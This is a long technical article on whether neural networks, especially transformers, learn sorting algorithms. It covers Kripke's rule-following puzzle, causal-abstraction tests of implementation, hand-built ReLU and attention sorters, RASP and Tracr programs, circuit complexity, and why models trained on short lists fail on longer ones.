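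Any neural network, even one with random weights, counts as an algorithm if each arithmetic operation is treated as a step. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) considers this view but sets a higher standard, that an algorithm should give a short and intelligible description of the programs that implement it. A sceptic can fairly say that a list of millions of multiplications is not what people mean by a sorting algorithm, even if it sorts.

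Finite size is a weaker objection, because every real computer has the same limitation. Bayless's model could take only about sixty numbers, so it fails on almost all lists, but Python's sorting routine also stops working when the memory is full. Blass and colleagues mention the compiler expert Gerhard Goos's saying that every compiler is almost always wrong, because it handles only finitely many programs correctly.

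With more memory, a Python routine sorts longer lists without any change to its instructions, but a network with a longer window may need new positional encodings and more training. The test is whether the rule in the weights would keep working if the network had more room, and the network's present size doesn't determine that.

### What correct answers leave open

Suppose that a network sorts a million test lists without a mistake. Infinitely many functions agree with sorting on all of those lists and differ from it elsewhere. The philosopher Saul Kripke built a famous puzzle on this point in a 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein. In the version given in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), a person who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant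 "quus", where

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus, so it is unclear what makes 125 the right answer rather than 5. A counterpart for sorting is "quorting", which means sorting any list of up to sixty numbers and reversing any longer list. No test on lists of up to sixty numbers can distinguish a network that sorts from one that quorts.

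*Rethinking Evaluation* concludes that a model based solely on finite past uses cannot capture the meaning of an expression. The same argument would apply to children, who also learn to sort from a finite number of examples, and Kripke's puzzle was originally about people, so the argument doesn't show a limitation specific to networks.

An investigator can also look beyond a network's past answers, because the weights determine its output for every list that fits in its window, including lists nobody has tried. If the window has room for sixty-one numbers, the investigator can run the network on a list of that length or study how it would compute the answer.

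Yet the weights don't determine whether a reversed list is a failed attempt at sorting or correct quorting. As *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) explains, Kripke's Wittgenstein finds the standard of correctness in public practice, where people agree on how to use a rule and correct each other. For a sorting model, the people who set the task provide that standard. They wanted sorted lists, so the reversed list is an error.

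Even if a model sorted every list correctly, its outputs would not reveal its method, because selection sort and merge sort return the same results by different steps. To find the method, researchers have to look at the mechanism inside the model. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes a similar point about the human mind. People's behaviour may fit a system of symbols and rules because that system correctly describes the problem they are solving, while the mechanism in their heads is more like a neural network that approximates that system very well.

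### What it takes to run an algorithm

Looking at the mechanism also raises the question of what it means for a physical system to run a given algorithm. An early answer required that the system's states could be matched with the algorithm's states in the same order. The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) objected that this condition is far too easy to satisfy. If we label five ticks of a clock with the five comparisons that merge sort makes on 31, 7, 58, 12, the clock counts as running merge sort. With suitable labels, any system that goes through enough different states would count as running any program.

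David Chalmers replied that the match has to cover what would have happened in other circumstances. If the list had been 58, 12, 31, 7, merge sort would have gone through different states, but the clock would have ticked as before. He also required the system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the algorithm's state and affect one another as the algorithm prescribes.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this requirement more precise using causal abstraction, a theory that researchers already apply to neural networks. A researcher proposes an algorithm and a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. The researcher then changes a state in the network, makes the corresponding change in the algorithm, and checks whether the results still match. In symbols,

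τ(Run(L<sub>i</sub>)) = Run(H<sub>ω(i)</sub>)

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network, ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm, and τ is the map between their states. The equation has to hold for every change that the test allows.

The new state usually comes from a run on a different input. Both sorting algorithms start on the list 31, 7, 58, 12 by comparing 31 with 7. Suppose a researcher believes a certain group of neurons stores the result. The researcher runs the network on 7, 31, 58, 12, where the first number is smaller than the second, and copies the state of those neurons into a run on 31, 7, 58, 12. Merge sort would now leave the left half as 31, 7, and merging would give 12, 31, 7, 58. Selection sort would take 31 as the smallest number so far, go on to find 12, write it, and compare the remaining numbers afresh, giving 12, 7, 31, 58.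 The two algorithms give the same output for every list in normal runs, but changing the result of this comparison would make them give different wrong answers.

Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results. Researchers could not find separate sets of neurons that stored these results. They found both results after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer so that each new coordinate combined several neurons. Swapping the results had the effects expected from the algorithm.

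### Maps that fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers may use any map, not just a rotation of the coordinates, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The proof needs a few conditions, which they consider reasonable: the set of possible inputs must be countable, each layer must preserve enough information to identify the input, each layer must have, for every possible output, a state that leads to it, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Under these conditions, merge sort would pass the test on a network that runs selection sort.

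This is possible because an internal state identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore recover the input, carry out the algorithm itself, and then find another internal state that makes the rest of the network produce the required output.

Sutter and colleagues also fitted such maps to language models that had to complete sentences. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the right completion is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names recur. A flexible nonlinear map made the models match this algorithm after nearly every swap, even when the weights were random and the model could not do the task. With linear maps, which include rotations, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model and rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

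Geiger and colleagues see this as a stronger version of the worry that Putnam and Searle raised, because testing what would have happened otherwise doesn't remove it. They accept the theorem and agree that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, but they deny that all of these claims explain anything. A good explanation predicts what the system will do in new cases, and a contrived map is unlikely to do so. One experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. The map no longer worked well when the test sentences contained names absent from the sentences used to fit it.

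Other researchers restrict the maps from the start. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that cannot magnify their inputs. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* takes the candidate variables from an established theory of the subject. For sorting, this would mean looking for variables such as comparisons, ranks or the last number written.

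Any restriction on the map may also exclude real structure in the network. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store sequences in a nonlinear form, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy. A sensible precaution is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. If it works equally well there, its success on the trained network is not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

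### Four kinds of evidence

No single test can establish that a network has learned a sorting algorithm, so the claim needs several kinds of evidence: how compact the learned solution is, whether it works beyond the training range, how it responds to intervention, and what pattern its errors follow.

A description of a network is compact if it is much shorter than the weights and still predicts what the network does. Fewer than one in 2<sup>99</sup> possible settings of the weights has a description at least 100 bits shorter than the weights, because there are far fewer short descriptions than settings. *Mathematical Informatics* therefore warns against expecting a compact algorithm in a network with generic weights. If researchers find one in a trained network, for instance by extracting a program from it, it is unlikely to be there by chance. A compact description is evidence against a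 lookup table, but a compact rule can still be wrong, like the one that never writes a number more than twice.

Success beyond the training range rules out rivals such as quorting, but it can't rule out every rival, because there is always some function that sorts correctly up to the longest list tested and fails on longer ones. Tests can also go beyond the training range in ways other than length. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can judge whether two faces have the same expression. If the child has learned a general procedure for sameness, it should work for arrows as soon as the child can tell up from down. Likewise, a network with a general sorting procedure should need to learn only the order of a new set of symbols, not how to sort them. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a part of the network outside the sorting procedure may have caused it.

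Interventions can distinguish algorithms that give the same output on every ordinary test list, as the tampered comparison of 31 and 7 shows. They are most convincing when the map is simple, the researcher fixed it before the test, and it predicts specific wrong answers on lists not used to find it. Damaging a group of neurons and seeing accuracy fall is weaker evidence, because many algorithms could depend on those neurons.

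A network's errors help show how it sorts, because a flawed procedure fails on the inputs that trigger the flaw. For example, a flawed sorting rule might fail on every list in which some number occurs three times, and on no others. If a network only interpolated between training examples, its errors would probably depend more on how far a list is from those examples.

Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows a simple algorithm on all but a few inputs. A longer algorithm that includes those exceptions would match the network exactly, but the simple one may explain more. It lets us trace a wrong answer to one internal state that recorded two different things as the same, after which the rest of the computation ran normally. This explanation gets weaker as the number of exceptions grows, and if every mistake needs its own exception, the supposed algorithm is turning into a lookup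 table.

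## How a neural network can sort a list

Researchers have built neural networks that sort lists, choosing every weight by hand so that they know in advance which algorithm each network uses. These designs show that a network's weights can encode several different sorting algorithms, but not whether training would find the same weights.

### Comparing and swapping with ReLU units

Many networks contain a simple unit called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero:

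ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

One such unit is enough to put two numbers in order:

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

If a is larger than b, ReLU(a − b) equals a − b, so subtracting it from a gives b and adding it to b gives a. Otherwise ReLU(a − b) is zero, and the same steps leave both numbers unchanged.

In *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks*, Huybrechs (2025) treats ReLU as an if-statement whose two branches must agree at the point where the condition switches, because a ReLU network's output is continuous. Swapping two numbers when they are out of order meets this requirement, because swapping equal numbers changes nothing. Sorting therefore fits the chain of continuous transformations in Chollet's argument. A program that returns 1 if a ≥ b and 0 otherwise does not fit it for real numbers, because its output jumps. For whole numbers, a ReLU network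 can compute even this program, since ReLU(a − b + 1) − ReLU(a − b) gives exactly those values.

A sorting network is a series of such comparisons in a fixed order. For three numbers, it can compare positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Given 3, 1, 2, it does the following:

| Positions | ReLU(a − b) | Smaller number | Larger number | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | ReLU(3 − 1) = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1, 3, 2 |
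| 2 and 3 | ReLU(3 − 2) = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 and 2 | ReLU(1 − 2) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1, 2, 3 |

The last comparison changes nothing here, but it is needed to sort the list 3, 2, 1. The result is exact for any three numbers, apart from rounding. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, there is no rounding for whole numbers up to about 16 million.

Eight tests, one for each three-item list of zeros and ones, are enough to prove that this network sorts every list of three numbers. According to a theorem called the zero-one principle, a fixed series of compare-and-swap steps that sorts every list of zeros and ones also sorts every other list. The proof relies on knowing how the network works, since tests alone could not rule out "quorting".

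Stabinger, Peer and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2021), in *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non–Local Tasks*, give a design that sorts three numbers with 72 parameters and five numbers with 340. The smallest networks they managed to train for the same tasks had 97 and 1,446 parameters.

Huybrechs built a much larger network, which sorts 16,384 numbers. All but 15.4 million of its 112 billion parameters are zero. An ordinary desktop computer constructed it in less than eight minutes and ran it in 30 milliseconds. Huybrechs acknowledges that this is still much slower than a conventional sorting program. One reason is that the network cannot use the result of one comparison to choose the next. For 1,024 numbers, a network of this design makes 28,160 comparisons, while merge sort needs at most 10,240.

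*Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, a 2022 paper on how accurately neural networks can approximate certain functions, uses a sorting network in one of its constructions to find the k-th largest of several numbers. A neural network built to approximate one function can therefore contain an exact algorithm for another.

The main limitation is the fixed length of the list. A network built for three numbers can sort two if the user adds a very large third one, but it has no input for a fourth. Stabinger and colleagues point out that a single comparator with 12 parameters can sort a list of any length if another program moves it along the list repeatedly, as in bubble sort. This loop is outside the network. A language model already has an outside loop, because the software runs it again after every token.

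### Finding the next number by attention

Suppose a language model has to sort 10, 15, 4, 9 and has already written 4 and 9. It now needs the smallest number in the list that is larger than 9. Finding this number is called successor search, and repeating the search sorts the list. The method resembles selection sort, but it examines all the numbers at once. It also doesn't need to cross any off, because the last number written shows how far the model has got.

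Attention can carry out this search. The 9 that the model has just written supplies the query q, and every number in the text supplies a key k. An idealized score for each key larger than the query is

score = −β(k − q)

where β is a positive number that controls how strongly attention favors the nearest key. Keys that are not larger than the query get such a low score that they receive almost no weight. This also excludes the numbers already in the output.

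If β is 1, then the score is −1 for 10 and −6 for 15, so softmax gives 10 a weight of 0.993 and 15 a weight of 0.007. If the list contains every whole number from 10 to 15, the weight on 10 falls to 0.63, and the weight on 11 is 0.23. Raising β to 5 brings the weight on 10 back to 0.993.

Even a weight of 0.63 can lead to the right answer if the network represents each number by its own direction in the vector space. The average then has a component of 0.63 along the direction for 10 and 0.23 along the direction for 11, and the model writes 10 because that component is the largest. If attention averaged the numbers themselves, the result would be about 10.57, which rounds to 11.

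Separate directions also let the network assign any score to any pair of numbers. In effect, the weights contain a table of scores, with 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries for whole numbers from 0 to 99. The network uses this small table and the same general procedure to sort four numbers or forty, whereas the construction by Yun and colleagues needed separate entries for every possible list.

*Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting* (Awasthi and Gupta, 2023) proves that a two-layer transformer with two attention operations per layer can sort in this way. The network's size depends on the vocabulary but not on the length of the list. The maximum length grows exponentially with the number of bits of precision in the weights.

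In their proof, the quantity corresponding to β is 3 ln n for a list of n numbers. With ten numbers, the correct number then gets at least 1,000 times as much weight as any number with a different value. Standard softmax doesn't adjust to list length in this way, which becomes a problem on long lists.

### Starting, stopping and repeated numbers

At the start of the output, there is no previous number to use as the query. The token that separates the input from the output can fill this role by acting like a number smaller than any in the list. For the list 10, 15, 4, 9 and a β of 1, the number 4 then gets a weight of 0.991.

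After the model has written 15, no larger number remains, but the softmax weights still have to add up to one, so the network needs a default target for its attention. The separator can also be this target if its score as a key is below that of any possible successor and above that of the excluded numbers. For whole numbers from 0 to 99 and a β of 1, a score of −110 would work. When attention falls on the separator, the model writes the closing bracket. Awasthi and Gupta avoid the problem by ending the process after n outputs.

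Repeated numbers are harder. Suppose the input is 9, 4, 9, 15 and the model has just written the first 9. If it searches for the next larger number, it writes 15 and skips the second 9. If the search also accepts equal numbers, it writes 9 forever. The model therefore has to determine whether it has written every copy of a number before moving on.

A single attention layer without positional encodings cannot do this, as *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* points out. Two partly finished texts show why:

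- 9, 9, 15, separator, 9, 9
- 9, 9, 9, 15, separator, 9

The next number should be 15 in the upper text and 9 in the lower one. But each text contains four 9s, one 15 and one separator, and ends in 9. The output of a single layer without positional encodings depends only on which token is last and how many times each token appears, so it must be the same for both texts.

Awasthi and Gupta solve the problem with two layers. In a GPT, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so numbers in the output can attend to the separator but numbers in the input cannot. The first layer uses this difference to mark each input number with +1 and each output number with −1. The second layer averages the marks on all copies of the number just written. For the upper text the average is zero, so the model moves on to 15. For the lower text it is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so the model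 writes another 9.

The network only has to detect whether the average is above zero, not compute the exact count. But the signal for the next larger number must be weaker than any positive average, or the network will move on too soon. For a number that occurs m times, the smallest positive average is 1/(2m − 1). The published proof allows a signal of up to 1/2, which seems to leave out the division by the number of copies, but a weaker signal fixes this.

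### A sorting program for transformers

Another method sorts the whole list in one pass by calculating where each number belongs. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) presents it as a program in RASP, the language Bayless mentioned. The paper had appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning and included experiments with trained transformers, so Bayless's critic was wrong to call it an untested preprint.

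In RASP, elementwise operations work on each position separately, like a transformer's token-wise network. A "select" operation compares every pair of positions and marks each pair yes or no. An "aggregate" operation averages the values at the selected positions, as attention does. RASP has no loops that repeat until some condition holds, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

The sorting program counts how many items are smaller than each item. That count is the item's place in the sorted list, if places are numbered from zero. For 31, 7, 58, 12, the program finds:

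| Item | Smaller items | New position |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 7, 12 | 2 |
| 7 | none | 0 |
| 58 | 31, 7, 12 | 3 |
| 12 | 7 | 1 |

Each position in the output then selects the item assigned to it. Without a tie-break, two 9s would get the same position and leave another position empty, so the program treats the earlier of two equal items as smaller.

Attention computes averages, not sums, so the network has to count indirectly. It adds a start token to the text, gives it the value 1, and gives every other token the value 0. For the item 31, attention selects the start token and the two smaller items, 7 and 12, so the average is 1/3. In general, with w smaller items, the average is x = 1/(1 + w), and the token-wise network recovers the count as w = 1/x − 1.

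The whole program fits in two layers with one attention operation each. It needs positional encodings, and every number must be able to attend to every other number. It would not work unchanged in a GPT, because the 31 at the start of the list could not attend to the 7 and 12 that follow.

Weiss and colleagues also trained a transformer to sort letters while rewarding it for matching the program's attention patterns. It got 99.0% of output tokens right, and its attention patterns looked similar to the program's. Without this guidance, a transformer may learn a different method. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) could often extract short programs from small trained transformers that handled longer inputs, but not from ones that failed on them.

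### Turning the program into weights

The RASP software by Weiss and colleagues works out how many layers and attention operations a program needs, but it doesn't produce the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote Tracr, a compiler that produces them. It translates each operation in a program into an attention or token-wise block, arranges the blocks in layers, and combines them into an ordinary transformer.

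In the compiled sorting model, the first layer counts, for each item, how many items are smaller, and attention in the second layer moves each item to its place. The second layer's token-wise network does nothing. Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100, so the selected tokens get almost equal weights and the rest get almost none.

The basic version requires all the numbers to be different. To handle repeats, Lindner and colleagues add a small multiple of each item's position to its value. With a multiplier of 0.01, for example, the list 9, 9, 4 becomes 9.00, 9.01, 4.02.

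Some of Tracr's token-wise networks are lookup tables. They store an output for each value of an intermediate variable, such as a count, rather than for each list, so the model as a whole is not a lookup table. Ordinary programs also use small tables of this kind.

Lindner and colleagues then compressed the sorting model by training a projection that squeezed its vectors into fewer dimensions, leaving the other weights unchanged. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs no longer closely matched those of the original. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The compressed model seemed to store the target position as a single quantity, while the original had a separate direction for each position. Whether this is still the same algorithm depends, as Blass and colleagues argued, on whether such a difference matters for the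 purpose at hand.

Compiled models are useful for testing interpretability methods because researchers know which program the method should find. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses 86 such programs. But compiled models are simpler and tidier than trained ones, so Lindner and colleagues treat success on them as a minimum requirement.

Later versions of RASP correspond more exactly to transformers. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) cites a proof that a program of depth k in C-RASP, a version based on counting, can answer a yes-or-no question about a text if and only if some transformer with k layers and fixed numerical precision can.

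### How much work sorting takes

An algorithm that learns about the items only by comparing them in pairs needs at least log<sub>2</sub>(n!) comparisons to sort n different items in the worst case. The items can arrive in n! orders, and each order needs a different rearrangement. A comparison has two possible results, so in the worst case it rules out at most half of the remaining orders. Ten items can arrive in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and log<sub>2</sub>(10!) is about 21.8, so the algorithm needs at least 22 comparisons, while selection sort makes 45.

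An attention layer that scores every position against every position, including itself, computes 100 scores for ten items. This is more work than a good conventional algorithm does, but the layer can compute all the scores in parallel. In merge sort, the next comparison often depends on the result of the previous one. A longer list requires more calculations in each attention layer but not more layers.

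Weiss and colleagues used the minimum number of comparisons needed to sort a list to argue that transformers lose some ability if they save time by scoring only some pairs of positions. This argument applies only to sorting by comparison. If the vocabulary is fixed, a model can count how often each number occurs and write the numbers out in order, without comparing any items. One of the transformers that Weiss and colleagues trained appeared to do roughly this.

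### Why a few layers are enough

Complexity theorists model parallel computation with circuits of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) compares depth to a program's running time on an ideal computer that does everything it can in parallel.

TC<sup>0</sup> is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and whose number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. These circuits use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates (*Transformers in Uniform TC<sup>0</sup>*, 2024). A majority gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if more than half of them are 1.

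Sorting is in this class, and the RASP program gives an idea of why. The circuit can do the following, each in a fixed number of layers:

1. Compare every pair of numbers by finding the highest binary digit in which they differ.
2. Count the smaller items for each item. A majority gate with some constant inputs added can check whether at least k items are smaller, and separate gates can check every k at once.
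3. Send each item to the output position that matches its count.

A longer list needs more gates but no more layers. Awasthi and Gupta credit the result to Chandra, Stockmeyer and Vishkin (1984).

Sorting networks made of comparators need more layers as the list grows, because each comparator has only two inputs. After d layers, an output can depend on at most 2<sup>d</sup> items. Even finding the minimum of n numbers with two-input steps takes about log<sub>2</sub> n layers, the depth of a construction in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024). Huybrechs's network for sorting 16,384 numbers has 105 hidden layers. Attention avoids this limit because one position can take input from the whole list at once.

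TC<sup>0</sup> also limits what a transformer can do. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) cites a proof that TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can reproduce any single pass through a transformer with a fixed number of layers, if the transformer's numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. The explicit constructions show that a transformer can sort, though this proof doesn't guarantee that it can solve every problem in TC<sup>0</sup>.

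Other tasks probably exceed the limit. Suppose someone shuffles five cups many times and describes each shuffle. A simple machine can track the order of the cups by updating it after each shuffle. But according to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a transformer of fixed depth probably cannot do this type of task for arbitrarily long sequences. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) gives another example, deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Both limits depend on the widely believed but unproven assumption that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than NC<sup>1</sup>, a class whose circuits may get slightly deeper as the input grows.

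Sorting needs only a few parallel steps, so it is a fairly undemanding test of whether a transformer can run an algorithm. If a model fails to sort, the cause is more likely to be its training, size or numerical precision than a basic limit of the architecture. Success is weak evidence that the model could follow a long chain of dependent steps in a single pass.

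## Why a model that sorts short lists can fail on longer ones

Researchers usually check whether a network has learned a sorting algorithm by testing it on lists longer than any in its training set, because a sorting algorithm works on lists of any length. A transformer trained on lists of 20 numbers will usually accept a list of 100 and return an answer, but the answer may be wrong.

A model that sorts short lists correctly often gets longer ones wrong. Awasthi and Gupta trained two-layer transformers on lists of up to 20 numbers between 1 and 100, and the networks sorted new lists of those lengths perfectly. With enough training data, they also sorted about 90% of fifty-number lists, but fewer than 1% of hundred-number lists. Neither more data nor more layers helped at length 100.

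Longer lists offer more chances to make a mistake, but this explains only a small part of the drop. If errors were independent and equally common at both lengths, a network that sorts 90% of fifty-number lists correctly would still sort 81% of hundred-number lists. A score below 1% means its accuracy on individual numbers had fallen below about 95.5%, so each step had become less reliable.

### Positions without training

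Many transformers learn a separate vector for each position in the text. If no training example reaches a position, its vector never acquires a useful value. When the longest training lists have 20 numbers, the list, a separator and the sorted list take up 41 positions, so a list of 21 numbers needs positions whose vectors were never trained.

One remedy is to vary the positions at which training examples appear. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* does this by placing several lists one after another in each training window, at a random offset. This trains every position vector even though no single list is long.

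Another remedy is to leave out positional encodings. A two-layer GPT can run successor search without them. According to *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), Kazemnejad and colleagues compared several encodings in 2023 and found that transformers with none did surprisingly well on longer inputs.

The networks in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* used learned position vectors and still sorted lists longer than any in their training data. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* therefore makes too strong a claim when it argues that a model that encodes absolute positions cannot generalize to longer inputs at all. Removing the encodings isn't always enough to make a model generalize, either.

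### Attention spreads out

Attention also becomes less selective as a list grows. Suppose the scores in an attention layer never differ by more than B. The best case for the right item is to score B above all n − 1 others, which gives it a softmax weight of

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e<sup>−B</sup>)

If B is 10, this is 0.996 for a list of 100 numbers but only 0.02 for a list of a million.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that this effect occurs in any ordinary transformer with a fixed vocabulary. Such a model has only finitely many starting vectors. Its later steps are continuous transformations and weighted averages, which keep the vectors, and therefore the scores, within fixed limits however long the text is. Because the scores are bounded, the weight on any single item shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

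Veličković and colleagues also measured the scores in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, as it processed about 4,000 tokens of code. The difference between the highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 across its attention operations and reached 14.8 in one of them. By the formula above, one token out of 4,000 can receive at most 7% of the weight when the difference is 5.7, but more than 99% when it is 14.8.

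A small weight can still give the right answer if each number has its own direction. With a B of 10 and the best possible scores, a wrong number outweighs the right one only if it occurs more than 22,000 times as often. The weights of copies also add up, so in a random list of a million numbers from 0 to 99, the roughly 10,000 copies of the right number can together get as much weight as a single copy among 100 different numbers. The effect is most likely to cause an error when the right number occurs once in a very long list.

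Veličković and colleagues trained a network with a single attention operation to report a property of the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 89.7% on sets of 128, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Without retraining the network, they then sharpened the softmax whenever the attention weights were too spread out, but this raised accuracy on sets of 1,024 only to 57.7%. Sharpening cannot help much when a wrong item has the highest score, so spread-out weights were probably not the main cause of the errors.

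### Longer lists contain different problems

Longer lists also require finer distinctions. If 20 different whole numbers between 1 and 100 are sorted, neighbouring numbers are about 5 apart on average, whereas with 100 they are exactly 1 apart. A network can therefore do well on short lists without reliably separating numbers that are close together. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* found this weakness in one of two learned ways of sorting.

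If numbers can repeat, longer lists also tend to contain more repeats. A random list of 20 numbers between 1 and 100 contains about 2 repeats on average, and a list of 100 contains about 37. In the main training set that Awasthi and Gupta used, 80% of the lists had only two to five numbers, so most of them contained no repeats. A test on 100 numbers therefore depends heavily on handling repeats, which the network has had little training in.

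### The RASP-L conjecture

Transformers cope with greater length on some tasks and not on others. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* tries to predict which, using RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. RASP-L programs use only small whole numbers. They can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but they can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of a list. According to the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

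1. A single transformer can compute the right next token at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program can describe that computation.
3. The training data is varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits it but fails on other inputs.

Sorting has a one-line RASP-L program, because simple successor search is enough for lists without repeats, which is the kind the experiments used.

The conjecture rests on the idea that training tends to find the shortest program that fits the data. If so, training would favour sorting over "quorting", which needs an extra rule for long lists. One experiment illustrates this preference. A network had to judge whether all 20 bits in a string were 1, and in training the last five always were. It could have learned to ignore those five, but it answered correctly on new strings in which one of them was 0. Ignoring them would take a longer RASP-L program than searching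 the whole string for a 0, which takes one line.

The researchers trained two-layer networks to sort lists of distinct numbers from a vocabulary of 100, with lengths from 1 up to a set maximum. When that maximum was 35 or more, the networks typically did well on lists of 50. Counting, finding the most frequent item and copying text that has no repeats also have short RASP-L programs, and networks generalized to longer inputs on all three. The researchers found no simple program for ordinary addition, for judging whether a string has an odd number of ones, or for copying text with repeats, and networks failed on longer inputs in these tasks.

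In a stronger test, the researchers shortened the program needed for addition by writing sums with the last digit first and labelling the matching digits. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers.

The conjecture has several gaps. It doesn't predict how far a network will generalize. Finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably infeasible, so nobody can check the third condition in advance. The conjecture also allows infinitely large weights, which let softmax pick out a single item at any length, removing the problem of spreading attention. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* argues that a large network with random starting weights mixes many computations together, so training may not easily find a short program even if one exists.

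### A proof for an idealized learner

Huang and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture in which an idealized learner replaces gradient descent. For each n, the learner looks only at transformers that have room for n tokens and give exactly the right output on every input of up to n/2 tokens. From these, it selects one whose penalty is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The penalty increases with the number of layers, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the strength of position-based attention to distant tokens.

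The theorem applies to any function that a single idealized transformer can compute at all input lengths, provided that its position-based attention is limited to nearby tokens and its positional encodings repeat after a fixed number of positions. For each such function, there is a threshold N<sub>0</sub>. When n exceeds N<sub>0</sub>, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens, even though it only had to fit inputs of up to n/2 tokens.

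The proof works by elimination. Because the penalty stays bounded, the learner only ever chooses among finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner rejects it once the training inputs reach that length, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

A function qualifies if it can be written as a program in C-RASP, the version of RASP based on counting. To sort numbers from 0 to 99, a program can count how often each number occurs in the input, before the separator, and in the output so far, after it. It then outputs the smallest number with fewer copies in the output than in the input, and stops when there is none. The guarantee should therefore cover sorting with a fixed vocabulary, including lists with repeats.

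Huang and colleagues also give a way to rule out a function. If we cut a text in half, the computation on the second half must need only a short summary of the first half, whose size grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Sorting meets this condition because 100 counts are enough to summarize the first half of a list, but copying an arbitrary text fails it because the order of every token matters.

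To test the theory, Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. Across eight algorithmic tasks and 17 simple formal languages, whether a task had a C-RASP program predicted whether the transformers succeeded on the longer inputs. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that membership in TC<sup>0</sup> predicts this much less precisely, since transformers generalize well on some tasks in that class and badly on others.

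Unlike a model in ordinary training, the idealized learner is given the right output for every short input, not just a sample, and always finds a nearly optimal solution. The transformers in the theorem multiply their attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, which counteracts softmax's tendency to spread attention more thinly over longer inputs. They also do most of their internal arithmetic exactly. The theorem covers transformers with a learned vector for each position or with no positional encodings, but most current language models use other types of positional encoding.

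The vocabulary is also fixed, so a list of numbers without repeats can't be longer than the vocabulary. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses an extension called C*-RASP, whose guarantee also covers vocabularies that grow during training but still assumes an idealized learner.

### How long the training lists must be

Huang and colleagues proved that the threshold N<sub>0</sub> exists, but not how large it is. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, derived the first bounds on the training length required. They consider two idealized transformers whose outputs differ by at most ε on all inputs of up to N tokens, and ask how large N must be for the outputs to stay close at every length. For one-layer transformers, it is enough for N to be on the order of the larger of

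2<sup>p/γ</sup> and L<sup>2</sup>Δ<sup>7</sup>|Σ|<sup>6</sup>τ<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup>

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest difference between unequal attention scores, and L measures the size of the weights. The positional encodings repeat every Δ positions, position-based attention reaches back at most τ tokens, and |Σ| is the vocabulary size.

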